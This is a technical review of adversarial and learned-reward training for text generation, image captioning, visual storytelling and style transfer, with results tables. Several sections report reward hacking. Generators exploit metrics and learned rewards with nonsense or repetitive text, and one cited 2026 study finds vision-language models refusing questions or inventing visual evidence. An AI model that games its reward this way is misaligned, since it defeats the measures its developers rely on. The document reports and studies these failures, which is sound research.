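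E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · ∇log q(x)] = E_p[∇log q(x)]

The right-hand side is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training. Drawing texts from one distribution and reweighting them to represent another is called importance sampling. In the two-text example from the first section, the weights are the same as with a KL penalty at β = 1 and again recover the reference frequencies. The target therefore stays fixed as long as the discriminator is close to ideal.

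The weights are very sensitive to errors in the discriminator, since a score of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.999 gives 999. MaliGAN controls this by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch and then subtracting a baseline. Suppose a batch contains three texts that score 0.01 and one that scores 0.04. SeqGAN would barely update the generator. In MaliGAN, the best text gets 58% of the total weight and the others get 14% each. Subtracting a baseline of 25% then moves the generator towards the best text and away from the other three, even though all four scored poorly.

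Dividing by the batch's own sum introduces some bias, because the sum is an estimate, but it greatly reduces the variance. Che and colleagues explain that the generator almost never writes the texts with enormous weights, so an ordinary-sized batch effectively leaves them out. This keeps training stable, but the generator learns little about the kinds of reference text it is missing.

The full version of MaliGAN adds two techniques. It takes the first N words from a real sentence and has the generator write the rest, with N shrinking during training, much as in MIXER. It also compares completions only with other completions of the same real opening, so that one easy sentence cannot receive all the weight in a batch. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, perplexity on test sentences was 138.2 with likelihood training, 125.3 with the basic version of MaliGAN and 123.8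 with the full version.

This gain is surprising because MaliGAN's ideal update is the same as likelihood training's, with sampling noise added. Che and colleagues attribute it to less overfitting, because a generator that memorizes noise in the training texts produces odd sentences that the discriminator can detect. A later comparison by Lu and colleagues gave the finding little support. They trained six text GANs on the same data and, for five of them, could measure the probability the model gave to unseen real text. In all five except Guo and colleagues' model, that probability was highest at the end of likelihood pretraining and fell during adversarial training.

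### Ranking sentences against each other

RankGAN, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaces the yes-or-no discriminator with a ranker. The ranker turns each sentence into a list of features and measures its cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, to a human-written reference sentence u. It then compares the generated sentence s with a set of human-written ones:

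P(s | u) = exp(γ · sim(s, u)) / Σ exp(γ · sim(s′, u))

The sum runs over s and the sentences in the set, and γ determines how sharply the score separates these sentences. The reward is the average of P over several reference sentences. The ranker learns to place human sentences above generated ones, while the generator learns to write sentences that rank above the human ones.

Because the similarity is bounded, a small γ keeps the reward from vanishing as a classifier's score can. With γ = 1, a generated sentence with a similarity of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.40 against one human sentence with a similarity of 0.7, and the lowest possible reward against one competitor is 0.12. With γ = 10, the 0.40 falls to 0.02. Lin and colleagues still used rollouts for unfinished sentences. The ranker also needs extra reference and comparison sentences for every score, and Lu and colleagues found that RankGAN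 needed more computation than the other methods as a result. The reward is not a simple function of the density ratio, and Lin and colleagues left open whether training converges to the reference distribution.

RankGAN scored 8.247 on the synthetic test, where lower is better, compared with 8.736 for SeqGAN. Human judges gave RankGAN's Chinese poems an average score of 4.52, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for those by human poets.

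### Giving the generator the discriminator's features

Rollouts estimate how good each token was but give the generator no guidance on what to write next. LeakGAN, by Guo and colleagues, passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator during writing. The discriminator computes a feature vector for a text, and its last layer turns that vector into a score, so texts with high scores occupy certain regions of the feature space. LeakGAN steers the generator towards those regions.

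The generator consists of two networks, the Manager and the Worker. After each token, the Manager receives the features of the unfinished text and outputs a goal, which is a direction in feature space. The Worker combines the last four goals with the words so far to produce the probabilities of the next token. Training pushes the Manager toward directions that lead to high scores from the discriminator. The Worker's reward for each token is the cosine similarity between the recent goals and the direction in which the features have moved. This reward is dense and less noisy, but it is biased, because following the Manager's direction does not necessarily improve the text. The generator also needs the discriminator after training, because the Manager requires new features from it for every token.

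LeakGAN also replaces the discriminator's raw scores with ranks. In a batch of B texts, the text with rank i receives

R = sigmoid(12 · (0.5 − i/B))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In a batch of four, the rewards are 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002, whether the best score was 0.9 or one in a billion. The generator therefore always gets a usable signal, even from a discriminator that rejects everything. The cost is that the ranks exaggerate trivial differences: a batch of four almost equally good texts gets the same four rewards. Guo and colleagues also ran one pass of likelihood training after every 15 adversarial passes, which keeps the generator close to the likelihood solution and helps preserve variety.

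LeakGAN scored 7.038 on the synthetic test, where lower is better. Its advantage was larger on sequences of 40 tokens, where it scored 7.191, compared with 10.310 for SeqGAN and 10.411 for likelihood training. In a questionnaire, 62 participants judged 55% of LeakGAN's news sentences to be real, compared with 24% of SeqGAN's and 65% of the genuine sentences. LeakGAN's sentences were fluent but often absurd. In one, the American Medical Association announced the arrest of militants, and in another, the Federal Reserve investigated a nuclear program.

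Not all of this came from the adversarial reward. LeakGAN already outperformed the other models at the end of pretraining, before the generator had received any reward from the discriminator, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself helped.

### A score for every word

*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) uses no rollouts. It trains a generator to fill blanks in real text and a discriminator to estimate, for each word, the probability D that it is the original one. The reward for a word is log D, and the model credits each choice with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of the words after it. A critic predicts this total, and the prediction serves as the baseline. Fedus and colleagues reported that the critic reduced the variance of the gradient tenfold and substantially improved training. The critic adds little computation because it is just one more output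 on the discriminator.

To score individual words, a discriminator must distinguish real words from generated ones. In "the director director guided the series", the generator may have written either "director", since the original could have read "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". A discriminator without the original context gave both words the same probability of being real, which sent the generator a misleading signal. Fedus and colleagues therefore also gave the discriminator the text with its blanks. Even with this context, a word can fit its surroundings but lead to a poor sentence, and only the rewards for later words reflect that.

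MaskGAN and the likelihood-trained model had the same architecture and trained on the same blanks, which made the comparison unusually well controlled. Fedus and colleagues collected 300 human ratings for each pair of models, comparing passages the models had written from scratch. For 40-word movie reviews, raters preferred MaskGAN in 44% of cases and the likelihood-trained model in 18%, with no preference in the rest. For 20-word news snippets, the margin was narrower, at 35% to 26%. MaskGAN also beat SeqGAN on the news snippets, by 37% to 32%. Although readers preferred its samples, MaskGAN had become far worse at predicting human-written text, as measured by perplexity, which rose from below 90 after pretraining to 400.

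### Mixtures in place of tokens

The second way around the problem changes the token so that ordinary backpropagation works. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato replaced the argmax with a softmax at temperature τ:

y = softmax((h + g)/τ)

The result is a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary. The discriminator receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, and its gradient passes through this average to the logits. If three words have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at τ = 5; 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1; and almost exactly 1, 0 and 0 at τ = 0.1.

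The relaxed gradient needs no rollouts and has much less variance than a policy gradient, because it contains information about every word in the vocabulary, not only the sampled one. But it is the gradient of a model that outputs blends of words, so it is biased for a model that outputs single words. Lowering τ reduces the bias but brings back the original problem. The derivative of the first word's weight with respect to its own logit falls from 0.22 at τ = 1 to 0.0005 at τ = 0.1, whereas at a near-tie between two words it is 2.5 at τ = 0.1. At low τ, a few samples therefore account for nearly all of the gradient.

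The blends also let the discriminator detect generated text without learning anything about language. Each token in real text is a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, while a generated token is a list of fractions such as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The discriminator can separate the two perfectly by checking whether the largest number is exactly 1. This rewards the generator for producing sharper blends rather than better sentences.

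Kusner and Hernández-Lobato softened the real text too. They put about 0.9 of the weight on the correct character, spread the rest over the others, and added the same Gumbel noise. Their aim was to stabilize training with noisy inputs, but the change also makes real and generated vectors overlap. Another remedy, the straight-through estimator, gives the discriminator discrete tokens and uses the softmax only to compute the gradient. The discriminator can then no longer use softness to tell generated text from real text, though the gradient remains biased. If the generator trains on its own blended vectors but later has to continue from discrete tokens, its prefixes will be unlike those in training, which is a new form of exposure bias.

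Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tested their GAN only on a toy language of arithmetic expressions such as "x+x-x/x", with at most 12 characters. A few samples nearly followed the language's rules, but many contained consecutive operators or x's, which the rules forbid.

Wasserstein GANs address the discriminator's easy win in a different way. They replace its probability with an unbounded score that may change only gradually between nearby inputs, so the gap between the average scores of real and generated inputs measures how far apart the two are. Suppose the real token is (1, 0) and the generator produces (0.7, 0.3). Because the two never coincide, the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the original GAN is at its maximum, and it stays there even when the generator reaches (0.99, 0.01). The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.42 to 0.01 over the same change, which gives the generator a useful training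 signal. But the distance still falls partly because the generator puts more of its probability on a single token. According to Fedus and colleagues, one such system used a convolutional network to generate all its characters at once, which avoids sampling tokens one after another. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) showed that a recurrent generator could also learn without a likelihood stage.

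TextGAN changes what the generator tries to match. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, had tried REINFORCE and found its variance very large, so they used a softmax blend without the Gumbel noise. Their generator does not maximize the discriminator's score. It minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the discriminator's features for real sentences, f, and for generated ones, f̃:

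MMD² = E[k(f, f′)] + E[k(f̃, f̃′)] − 2 E[k(f, f̃)]

Here k measures the similarity between two feature vectors. The second term penalizes generated sentences for resembling each other, and the third rewards them for resembling real ones, so in principle the objective directly penalizes a lack of variety. In practice, each batch had only 256 sentences, too few for a reliable estimate with 900 features per sentence. Zhang and colleagues tried compressing the features to 200, with mixed results.

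TextGAN first trained its discriminator to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped, which forced it to learn about word order. TextGAN scored 0.13 on BLEU-4, compared with 0.04 for SeqGAN, and the average features of its sentences closely matched those of real ones. The discriminator still gave TextGAN's sentences only about a 5% probability of being real, because matching the averages left many other differences that a classifier could detect. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018) continued this line of work with a different measure of distance between the features of real and generated sentences.

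In 2018, Lu and colleagues found the relaxed methods much less reliable than SeqGAN and its variants, with output that was seldom readable. *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) combined the Gumbel-softmax with a stronger generator, which uses a memory to relate distant words, and a discriminator that examines each sentence through several embeddings. A single setting controls the trade-off between the quality and variety of its output. Nie and colleagues describe it as the first GAN with the Gumbel-softmax to generate realistic text. They found that all three components were critical to the result, so the better gradient from the Gumbel-softmax was only part of the explanation.

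### The methods on common data

Each of these papers reported an improvement over SeqGAN or likelihood training, usually on its own choice of data and settings. Lu and colleagues, who included developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, trained the main methods on the same 200,000 news sentences. The first column of numbers shows how much the generated sentences overlap with real ones, where higher is better. The second, Self-BLEU, shows how much the generated sentences overlap with each other, where higher means less variety.

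| Method | BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.249 | 0.316 |
| SeqGAN | 0.178 | 0.463 |
| MaliGAN | 0.168 | 0.470 |
| RankGAN | 0.178 | 0.448 |
| LeakGAN | 0.437 | 0.668 |
| MaskGAN | 0.094 | 0.140 |
| TextGAN | 0.153 | 0.967 |

Likelihood training beat SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN on both BLEU, which measures overlap with real sentences, and variety. LeakGAN's sentences overlapped more with real ones than those from likelihood training, but were also much more alike. TextGAN repeated nearly the same phrases, even though its objective was meant to preserve variety. MaskGAN had the lowest BLEU score even though human raters had preferred it to SeqGAN, which suggests that the measure, the settings or both did not suit it. No refinement to the estimator had clearly made a discriminator's score more useful than the likelihood loss.

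### The estimator in use today

Language model training in 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the policy gradient, including when the reward comes from a discriminator. It still uses the baseline but no longer uses the rollouts. The model writes a complete text and receives one score, which applies to every token. The baseline is either a learned prediction, as in MaskGAN, or the average score of several texts the model wrote for the same prompt, as in the widely used algorithm GRPO.

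Suppose a model writes four sentences for one prompt and the discriminator scores them 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives weights of +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. If the last sentence is "she drank the piano", all four of its words get −0.4, including the three harmless ones. The penalty on those three is offset only because they also appear in better sentences. This method assigns credit less precisely than SeqGAN's and has more variance per text, but it takes far less computation. For texts of 1,000 tokens, 16 rollouts per token would require about 8 million extra tokens for each text. A group of 16 complete texts contains 16,000 tokens, and the model learns from all of them.

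The full version of MaliGAN had already compared completions of the same opening with each other, for much the same reason, because a score is more informative when compared with scores for other attempts at the same task. The starting point has changed most since then. SeqGAN's generator began as a small network trained on 10,000 to 16,000 short texts, and without enough pretraining, the discriminator rejected nearly everything the generator wrote. A pretrained language model usually produces at least some good answers to a prompt, so the scores within a group of answers differ enough for the model to learn from them.

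Soft tokens limit what can supply the reward, because whatever scores the text must accept blends of tokens from the generator's vocabulary. This rules out language models with a different vocabulary and verifiers that run code or check answers. A policy gradient, by contrast, works with any program that can score a finished text.

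## Learned rewards for image captions and visual stories, 2017–2019

Most early text GANs generated free-standing sentences, so their discriminators only had to judge whether a sentence looked real. A caption must also match its image. By 2016, likelihood-trained models could produce fairly accurate captions, but these were generic. In *Speaking the Same Language*, Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) showed that one such model described four different skiing photographs as "a man riding skis down a snow covered slope". More than half of its captions were exact copies of ones in the training data.

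### What happens when a metric is the reward

The standard metrics did not penalize generic captions, because common phrases are more likely than unusual ones to match the reference captions. *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* (Dai, Fidler and colleagues, 2017) reported that a likelihood-trained model scored 102.0 on CIDEr on MSCOCO, while human captions scored 84.9.

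Training directly on a metric made the problem worse. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced a policy gradient method that compares each sampled caption with the one the model writes by always picking its most probable word. The sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher. The method raised the best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. When Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues (2018) used the method in *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions*, CIDEr rose from 101.6 to 116.1, but the share of the vocabulary that appeared in the captions fell from 9.2% to 5.1%.

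SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in the references, agreed with human ratings much better than CIDEr did. But SPICE largely ignores fluency, and when Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used it as the reward in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, the captions ran on with phrases like "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". They concluded that a metric must give high scores to captions that people like and must not give them to other captions. SPICE met only the first condition. A study of a metric's agreement with human ratings can easily miss this problem, because it covers captions written by people and existing models, whereas training searches for whatever captions score highest.

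Adding CIDEr to SPICE restored fluency. Human raters preferred the resulting captions to those of a model trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, even though the model trained on the mixture scored higher on all four metrics.

### Discriminators that compare the caption with the image

Dai and colleagues trained their generator with a policy gradient and rollouts, as in SeqGAN. Their discriminator converts the image and the caption into vectors and computes the probability D from the dot product of the two. It trains on human captions of the image, generated captions of the image, and human captions of other images, and learns to accept only the first kind:

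E_human[log D] + α · E_generated[log(1 − D)] + β · E_mismatched[log(1 − D)]

Without the mismatched pairs, the discriminator could ignore the image and accept any fluent caption. The pairs also change which captions the reward favors. If p(x) is the probability that people write caption x for this image, q(x) is the generator's probability and m(x) is how often x describes other images, the ideal discriminator's odds are p(x) / (α · q(x) + β · m(x)). Suppose α and β are both ½, the weights that Dognin and colleagues used, and the generator matches the human distribution. The discriminator then assigns a probability of 0.67 to a caption that fits only this image and 0.50 to one that people write equally often for every image. The reward therefore keeps pushing the generator toward specific captions even after the generator has matched the human distribution.

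This pressure may have contributed to the main failure Dai and colleagues found, incorrect details such as the wrong hat color or number of people. They suggested that details were rare in the training data and that the emphasis on variety encouraged the generator to include more of them.

Shetty and colleagues trained their caption generator with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of a policy gradient. Their discriminator received an image with a set of five captions and compared each caption with the image and with the other four. It also trained on sets of human captions paired with the wrong image. When the discriminator received only one caption at a time, the generator suffered mode collapse, and its vocabulary shrank to 812 words, from 1,367 after likelihood training. The discriminator's pressure on the generator was too weak to prevent this, although in theory a discriminator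 learns to reject any caption that the generator overuses. With five captions at a time, the vocabulary grew to 1,810 words, and to 2,547 when the generator also had to match the discriminator's average features for human captions.

The table compares captions from the full models with those of likelihood-trained models and people. The first three rows measure overlap with reference captions.

| Measure | Likelihood | Adversarial | Human |
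|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (Dai and colleagues) | 29.9 | 20.7 | 19.2 |
| METEOR (Dai and colleagues) | 24.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| CIDEr (Dai and colleagues) | 102.0 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| Vocabulary, in words (Shetty and colleagues) | 1,085 | 2,176 | 7,253 |
| Captions not in the training data (Shetty and colleagues) | 44% | 73% | 95% |

Human ratings did not fall with the metric scores. Dai and colleagues had 30 people make about 3,000 comparisons, and raters preferred the adversarial captions to the likelihood ones in 61% of cases. They preferred the adversarial model's captions to human captions 24% of the time, and the likelihood model's 9% of the time. Shetty and colleagues asked specifically about correctness and relevance and found almost no difference. On 482 images, raters judged the adversarial caption better in 37% of cases and worse in 35%. The adversarial reward made captions more varied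 and natural, but there is little sign that it made them more accurate.

Some of the 61% may not come from training. Dai and colleagues generated test captions by searching for those with the highest expected discriminator score, whereas a likelihood model normally searches for the most probable ones. The discriminator also inflated their results on a second test, which used each generated caption to search for its image among 5,000. When they ranked the images by discriminator score, the right one came first for 14.3% of adversarial captions and 5.1% of likelihood captions. When they ranked the images by the generators' own probabilities, the figures were 12.0% and 9.9%.

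Dognin and colleagues combined a discriminator reward, log D, with CIDEr. They used the self-critical baseline, which needs only one sampled caption and no rollouts. With the discriminator reward alone, the captions scored 97.5 on CIDEr and used 11.0% of the vocabulary. Adding CIDEr to the reward, with a weight of 5, raised the score to 111.1 but reduced vocabulary use to 7.3%. Raters picked captions from the combined version as the best more often than captions from likelihood training or CIDEr training. Dognin and colleagues also tried the Gumbel-softmax, but training often became unstable after 15 passes over the data.

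### Learning a reward for stories

In visual storytelling, a model writes a short story about a sequence of photographs, usually one sentence per photograph. Reference texts help even less here, because two good stories about the same five photographs may share hardly any phrases. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) first trained models with four standard metrics as rewards, using VIST, a collection of about 10,000 photo albums with stories.

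The model trained with METEOR as its reward raised its METEOR score from 34.8 to 40.2 by writing nonsense. One story began "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continued with sentences such as "The and it were to be the". METEOR matches words and short phrases, including synonyms, so strings of common words can match much of almost any reference. The share of single words that matched a reference rose from 62.3% to 68.1%, while BLEU-4, which depends on longer sequences, fell by half. The model trained with ROUGE-L learned to repeat "we the was a . and to the" and scored zero on both BLEU-4 and CIDEr.

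As rewards, BLEU and CIDEr gave the model little to learn from, because many sensible stories shared no three-word sequence with a reference and so scored close to zero. Training on CIDEr even lowered the CIDEr score, from 8.7 to 8.1.

Wang and colleagues replaced the metric with adversarial reward learning (AREL). Its discriminator, which they call the reward model, gives each story x a reward R(x). The method treats the reward as a statement about probability by defining a Boltzmann distribution:

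p_R(x) = exp(R(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible stories. Adding 1 to a story's reward makes it about 2.7 times as probable under p_R. The reward is ideal when p_R equals the distribution of human stories, p, so that R(x) is log p(x) plus a constant. The generator q and the reward model play the game

max over q, min over R: KL(p ‖ p_R) − KL(q ‖ p_R)

Z is impossible to compute, but log Z appears in both divergences and cancels. The part that depends on the reward model is E_q[R(x)] − E_p[R(x)], so the reward model learns to raise the rewards of human stories and lower those of generated ones. (Wang and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign but describe the same goal.) The generator minimizes KL(q ‖ p_R), which means maximizing

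E_q[R(x)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the generator's distribution, a measure of its variety. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The generator trains on human stories by maximum likelihood with scheduled sampling.
2. The generator writes stories. The reward model scores each sentence together with its photograph, and an update widens the gap between human and generated sentences.
3. The generator writes new stories, and a policy gradient weights each by R(x) − log q(x) − b, where b is a baseline. The −log q(x) term comes from the entropy and favors stories that the generator rarely writes.
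4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate, with a switch every 50 or 100 rounds.

### How AREL differs from a plain GAN

AREL rewards the generator with a raw score, where a plain GAN uses a function of a probability, and it adds the entropy term. For a fixed reward, the best generator is therefore p_R itself, not one that writes only the top-scoring story. A KL penalty with β = 1 gives the same optimum if the starting model assigns every text the same probability.

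In practice, AREL fell well short of this ideal. The gap between average rewards can grow without limit, and Wang and colleagues found that unbounded rewards made training oscillate severely, so they limited each sentence's reward to between −1 and 1. Under p_R, no sentence can then be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as another, whereas a real sentence is vastly more probable than a random string of words. A generator that matched p_R exactly would therefore write almost random words. AREL's fluency must come from the likelihood stage, and the reward must make only limited corrections.

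The bound also means that the learned reward gives only the direction of the generator's error, while a GAN's log-odds also give its size. In the first section's two-text example, the best bounded reward is +1 for A and −1 for B whenever the generator writes A less often than people do, whether it writes A 20% or 79% of the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that AREL avoids the unstable and vanishing gradients of plain GANs. That argument comes from image GANs, where the gradient passes through the discriminator. With a policy gradient, AREL can still lose its training signal if the reward model becomes good enough to give every generated story a reward near −1.

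Wang and colleagues compared all these rewards on the same generator. For the last column, judges saw a human story and a generated one about the same photographs and had to pick the human one. Each method's figure comes from 150 stories, each seen by five judges.

| Training | METEOR | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with scheduled sampling | 34.8 | 13.7 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
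| METEOR reward | 40.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 34.6 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr reward | 34.9 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| Plain GAN | 35.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 34.3% |
| AREL | 35.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

AREL and likelihood training scored nearly the same on the metrics, but judges who compared their stories directly found AREL's more relevant to the photographs in 62% of cases and the likelihood model's in 25%. The plain GAN achieved about three quarters of AREL's gain in fooling judges, so most of that gain came from having a discriminator at all. AREL still beat the GAN in direct comparisons, by 53% to 36% on relevance and 49% to 32% on expressiveness.

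### Is a learned reward harder to exploit?

Wang and colleagues claim that the reward AREL learns is more robust than a metric. Training with AREL did not produce the kind of nonsense that training on METEOR did, as one would expect when the reward model keeps training on the generator's stories. But they did not freeze the finished reward model and train a new generator on it, so their results don't show whether the reward itself is robust or whether the continued training prevented the nonsense.

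An independent error analysis of AREL was less favorable. For *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, Modi and Parde (2019) retrained AREL and compared its stories with those of two systems that used no discriminator. They found repeated sentences in 19.7% of AREL's stories and in 15.4% and 2.1% of the others'. Out-of-place captions, typically starting "This is a picture of", appeared in 29.0% of AREL's stories and in 15.8% and 0% of the others'. One AREL story consecutively repeated that the flowers were so beautiful, but still scored 34.0 on METEOR.

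A system without a learned reward often made the same errors, so these are not clear cases of reward exploitation, but they do show a gap in the reward. AREL writes its five sentences in parallel and scores each one separately, so the generator is not penalized for repeating a sentence. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, argued that maximizing an implicit reward does not necessarily improve a story, and returned to hand-written criteria. Their reward sums scores for mentioning what is in the photographs, following on from the previous sentence, and not repeating earlier phrases. They reported better results than AREL in human evaluation, although their model scored lower on METEOR (33.9 compared with 35.2).

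The clearest evidence on frozen learned rewards came later, in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). It describes a captioner trained on the score of CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. The CLIP score rose from 0.76 to 0.86, while CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. One caption of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Although CLIP had been trained on a huge collection of images and texts, the captioner exploited it much as Wang and colleagues' model had exploited METEOR.

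The remedy in the same paper resembles a discriminator. An extra output on CLIP learned to tell human captions from copies with repeated, missing, inserted or shuffled words, and its score became part of the reward. The CIDEr score recovered to 71.0, and raters preferred the new captions to those of a CIDEr-trained model by 51% to 31%. The grammar scorer stayed fixed while the captioner trained, so it could cover only the kinds of error its designers had anticipated, and a reward learned from data can therefore still be exploited.

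### Rewards for captions and stories in 2025 and 2026

Current captioners are mostly large vision-language models, and their developers increasingly look for rewards that a program can check. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) replaced self-critical training with GRPO. *CapRL* (2025) changed the reward. A language model that cannot see the image answers questions about it from the caption alone, and the caption earns a reward for correct answers. For example, a caption that mentions a red frisbee lets the model answer a question about the frisbee's color. The method avoids having a model rate overall quality, because captioners learn to exploit such judges' preferences for long or short answers. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the approach to video.

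Question-based rewards credit a caption for containing the answers but do not penalize false details that no question covers. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has made captions too long and prone to severe hallucination, and it rewards correctness separately from completeness. *VCap* (2026) also scores both, fact by fact, and is meant to remain reliable when the reference captions are weak or incomplete. Reward exploitation remains a problem in vision-language training more widely. In experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on imperfect rewards learned to refuse questions whatever the image showed, invent visual evidence, or fill answer templates with keywords.

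Stories are harder to check than captions, because a good story may include feelings and events that no photograph shows. Researchers still design rewards for particular qualities. *Entity Re-identification in Visual Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, focuses on recognizing the same people and objects from one image to the next. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) lists unstable training as a continuing problem for reinforcement learning in this field. In 2026, researchers again used discriminators for story generation, alongside other rewards.

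## Style classifiers as rewards in text style transfer, 2017–2020

Text style transfer rewrites a sentence in another style while keeping its content, for example by turning "The chicken was delicious" into "The chicken was bland", or an informal message into a formal one. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual training data as sentences with a style label, but no two sentences known to have the same content in different styles. Caption and story datasets, by contrast, pair each image with texts that people wrote about it. Most style transfer experiments used Yelp reviews and took the sentiment label from the star rating.

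Unpaired data show what negative sentences look like as a group, but not which negative sentence corresponds to a given positive one. A generator that ignored its input and copied random negative reviews would match the reference distribution exactly, so an ideal discriminator that examined only the outputs could not distinguish them from the reference data. One of Li and colleagues' baselines comes close to this by returning the real sentence in the target style whose content is most similar to the input's. On Yelp, a sentiment classifier assigned the target sentiment to 95.4% of its outputs, but their BLEU overlap with human rewrites was only 0.4 out of 100.

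### A classifier on the code or on the output

Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, used a classifier as an adversary inside the model. An encoder turns the sentence into a list of numbers, the latent code z, and a decoder writes a sentence from z and a style label. If z contains no style information, the decoder has to take the style from the label, and switching the label should change the style and nothing else. A discriminator therefore tries to identify the original style from z, while the encoder and decoder minimize

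L_rec − λ · L_adv

Here L_rec is the loss for reproducing the original sentence, L_adv is the discriminator's classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the adversary.

With this adversary, only 48.3% of the rewritten sentences had the right sentiment according to a separate classifier. Shen and colleagues then extended the comparison to all of the decoder's hidden states, as in Professor Forcing. One discriminator compared the states for real negative sentences with those for positive sentences rewritten as negative, and another did the same in the opposite direction. This raised accuracy to 78.4%. The gain was larger on a cipher that replaced every word with a code word, where BLEU rose from 7.2 to 57.4. Unlike sentiment transfer, a cipher has a one-to-one mapping and therefore one correct solution, which the statistics of the language can reveal without paired examples.

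In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) used a style classifier to train a generator. The generator produces a sentence x from a latent code and a requested style c, and its loss includes −log D(c | x), where D(c | x) is the classifier's probability that x has style c. They avoided a policy gradient by replacing tokens with softmax mixtures. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated text from real text, the classifier was trained on both labeled sentences and generated ones, with each generated sentence labeled with the requested style even if the generator had failed to produce it. With 2,837 labeled sentences, 85.1% of the generated sentences had the requested sentiment, compared with 82.2% for a similar model without the classifier loss.

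Later systems used the classifier's score as a reward in policy-gradient training. *Unpaired Sentiment-to-Sentiment Translation* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to delete emotional words and another to write a sentence with the requested sentiment from what was left. It used the reward to train the deleting network. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) trained two models to rewrite whole sentences, one for each direction of transfer, and kept the classifier fixed. Both systems combined the style score with a score for content preservation.

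A style classifier compares two kinds of human text, whereas a GAN's discriminator compares human text with the generator's output. If it is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the ideal style classifier's odds that a sentence is positive are the sentence's probability among positive texts divided by its probability among negative ones, regardless of how often the generator writes it. If "the food was good" makes up one in 1,000 positive sentences and one in 10,000 negative ones, the classifier gives it 0.91. If "great great great service" makes up one in a million positive sentences and one in a billion negative ones, it gets 0.999. An ideal GAN discriminator would give that second sentence only 0.0001 once it made up 1% of the generator's output. Even a perfect style classifier therefore rewards emphatic text more than typical text. A toxicity classifier used to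 reward a large language model has a similar limitation, because a reply that avoids the question can be perfectly non-toxic.

### How generators exploit the classifier

When Luo and colleagues trained with the reward alone, the model could rewrite "We sit down and got some really slow and lazy service" as "We sit down and got some really great and great service". The repeated "great" produced a high style score, and the unchanged words produced a high content score. The full method alternated reward training with likelihood training on sentence pairs that the models generated. One model rewrote a real sentence and the other learned to restore it, so the target in likelihood training was always human text. Judges rated the Yelp outputs from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and an output counted as a success if it scored at least 4 on each.

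| Training | Style | Content | Fluency | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 4.29 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 43% |
| Likelihood only | 3.45 | 4.19 | 4.31 | 41% |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 54% |

The judges also found the style stronger with the reward, but the reward damaged content and especially fluency, which it did not measure directly.

A generator can also pick a word with the right sentiment that makes no sense in its sentence. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of Hu and colleagues' method in which one output was "maintenance is equally hilarious". The method's negative outputs had a perplexity of 116 and its positive outputs 240, compared with 36 and 39 for real reviews.

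Content is even easier to lose. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) pointed out that a model can score 100% on a style classifier by writing only words in the target style. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Shen and colleagues' system turned "Worst cleaning job ever!" into "Great food and great service!" It scored 93.2% for sentiment but only 1.17 on BLEU, which measured overlap with the input. That system didn't use an output classifier as a reward, but Xu and colleagues' system did, and it failed in the same way without pretraining, scoring 85.7% for sentiment and 1.08 on BLEU.

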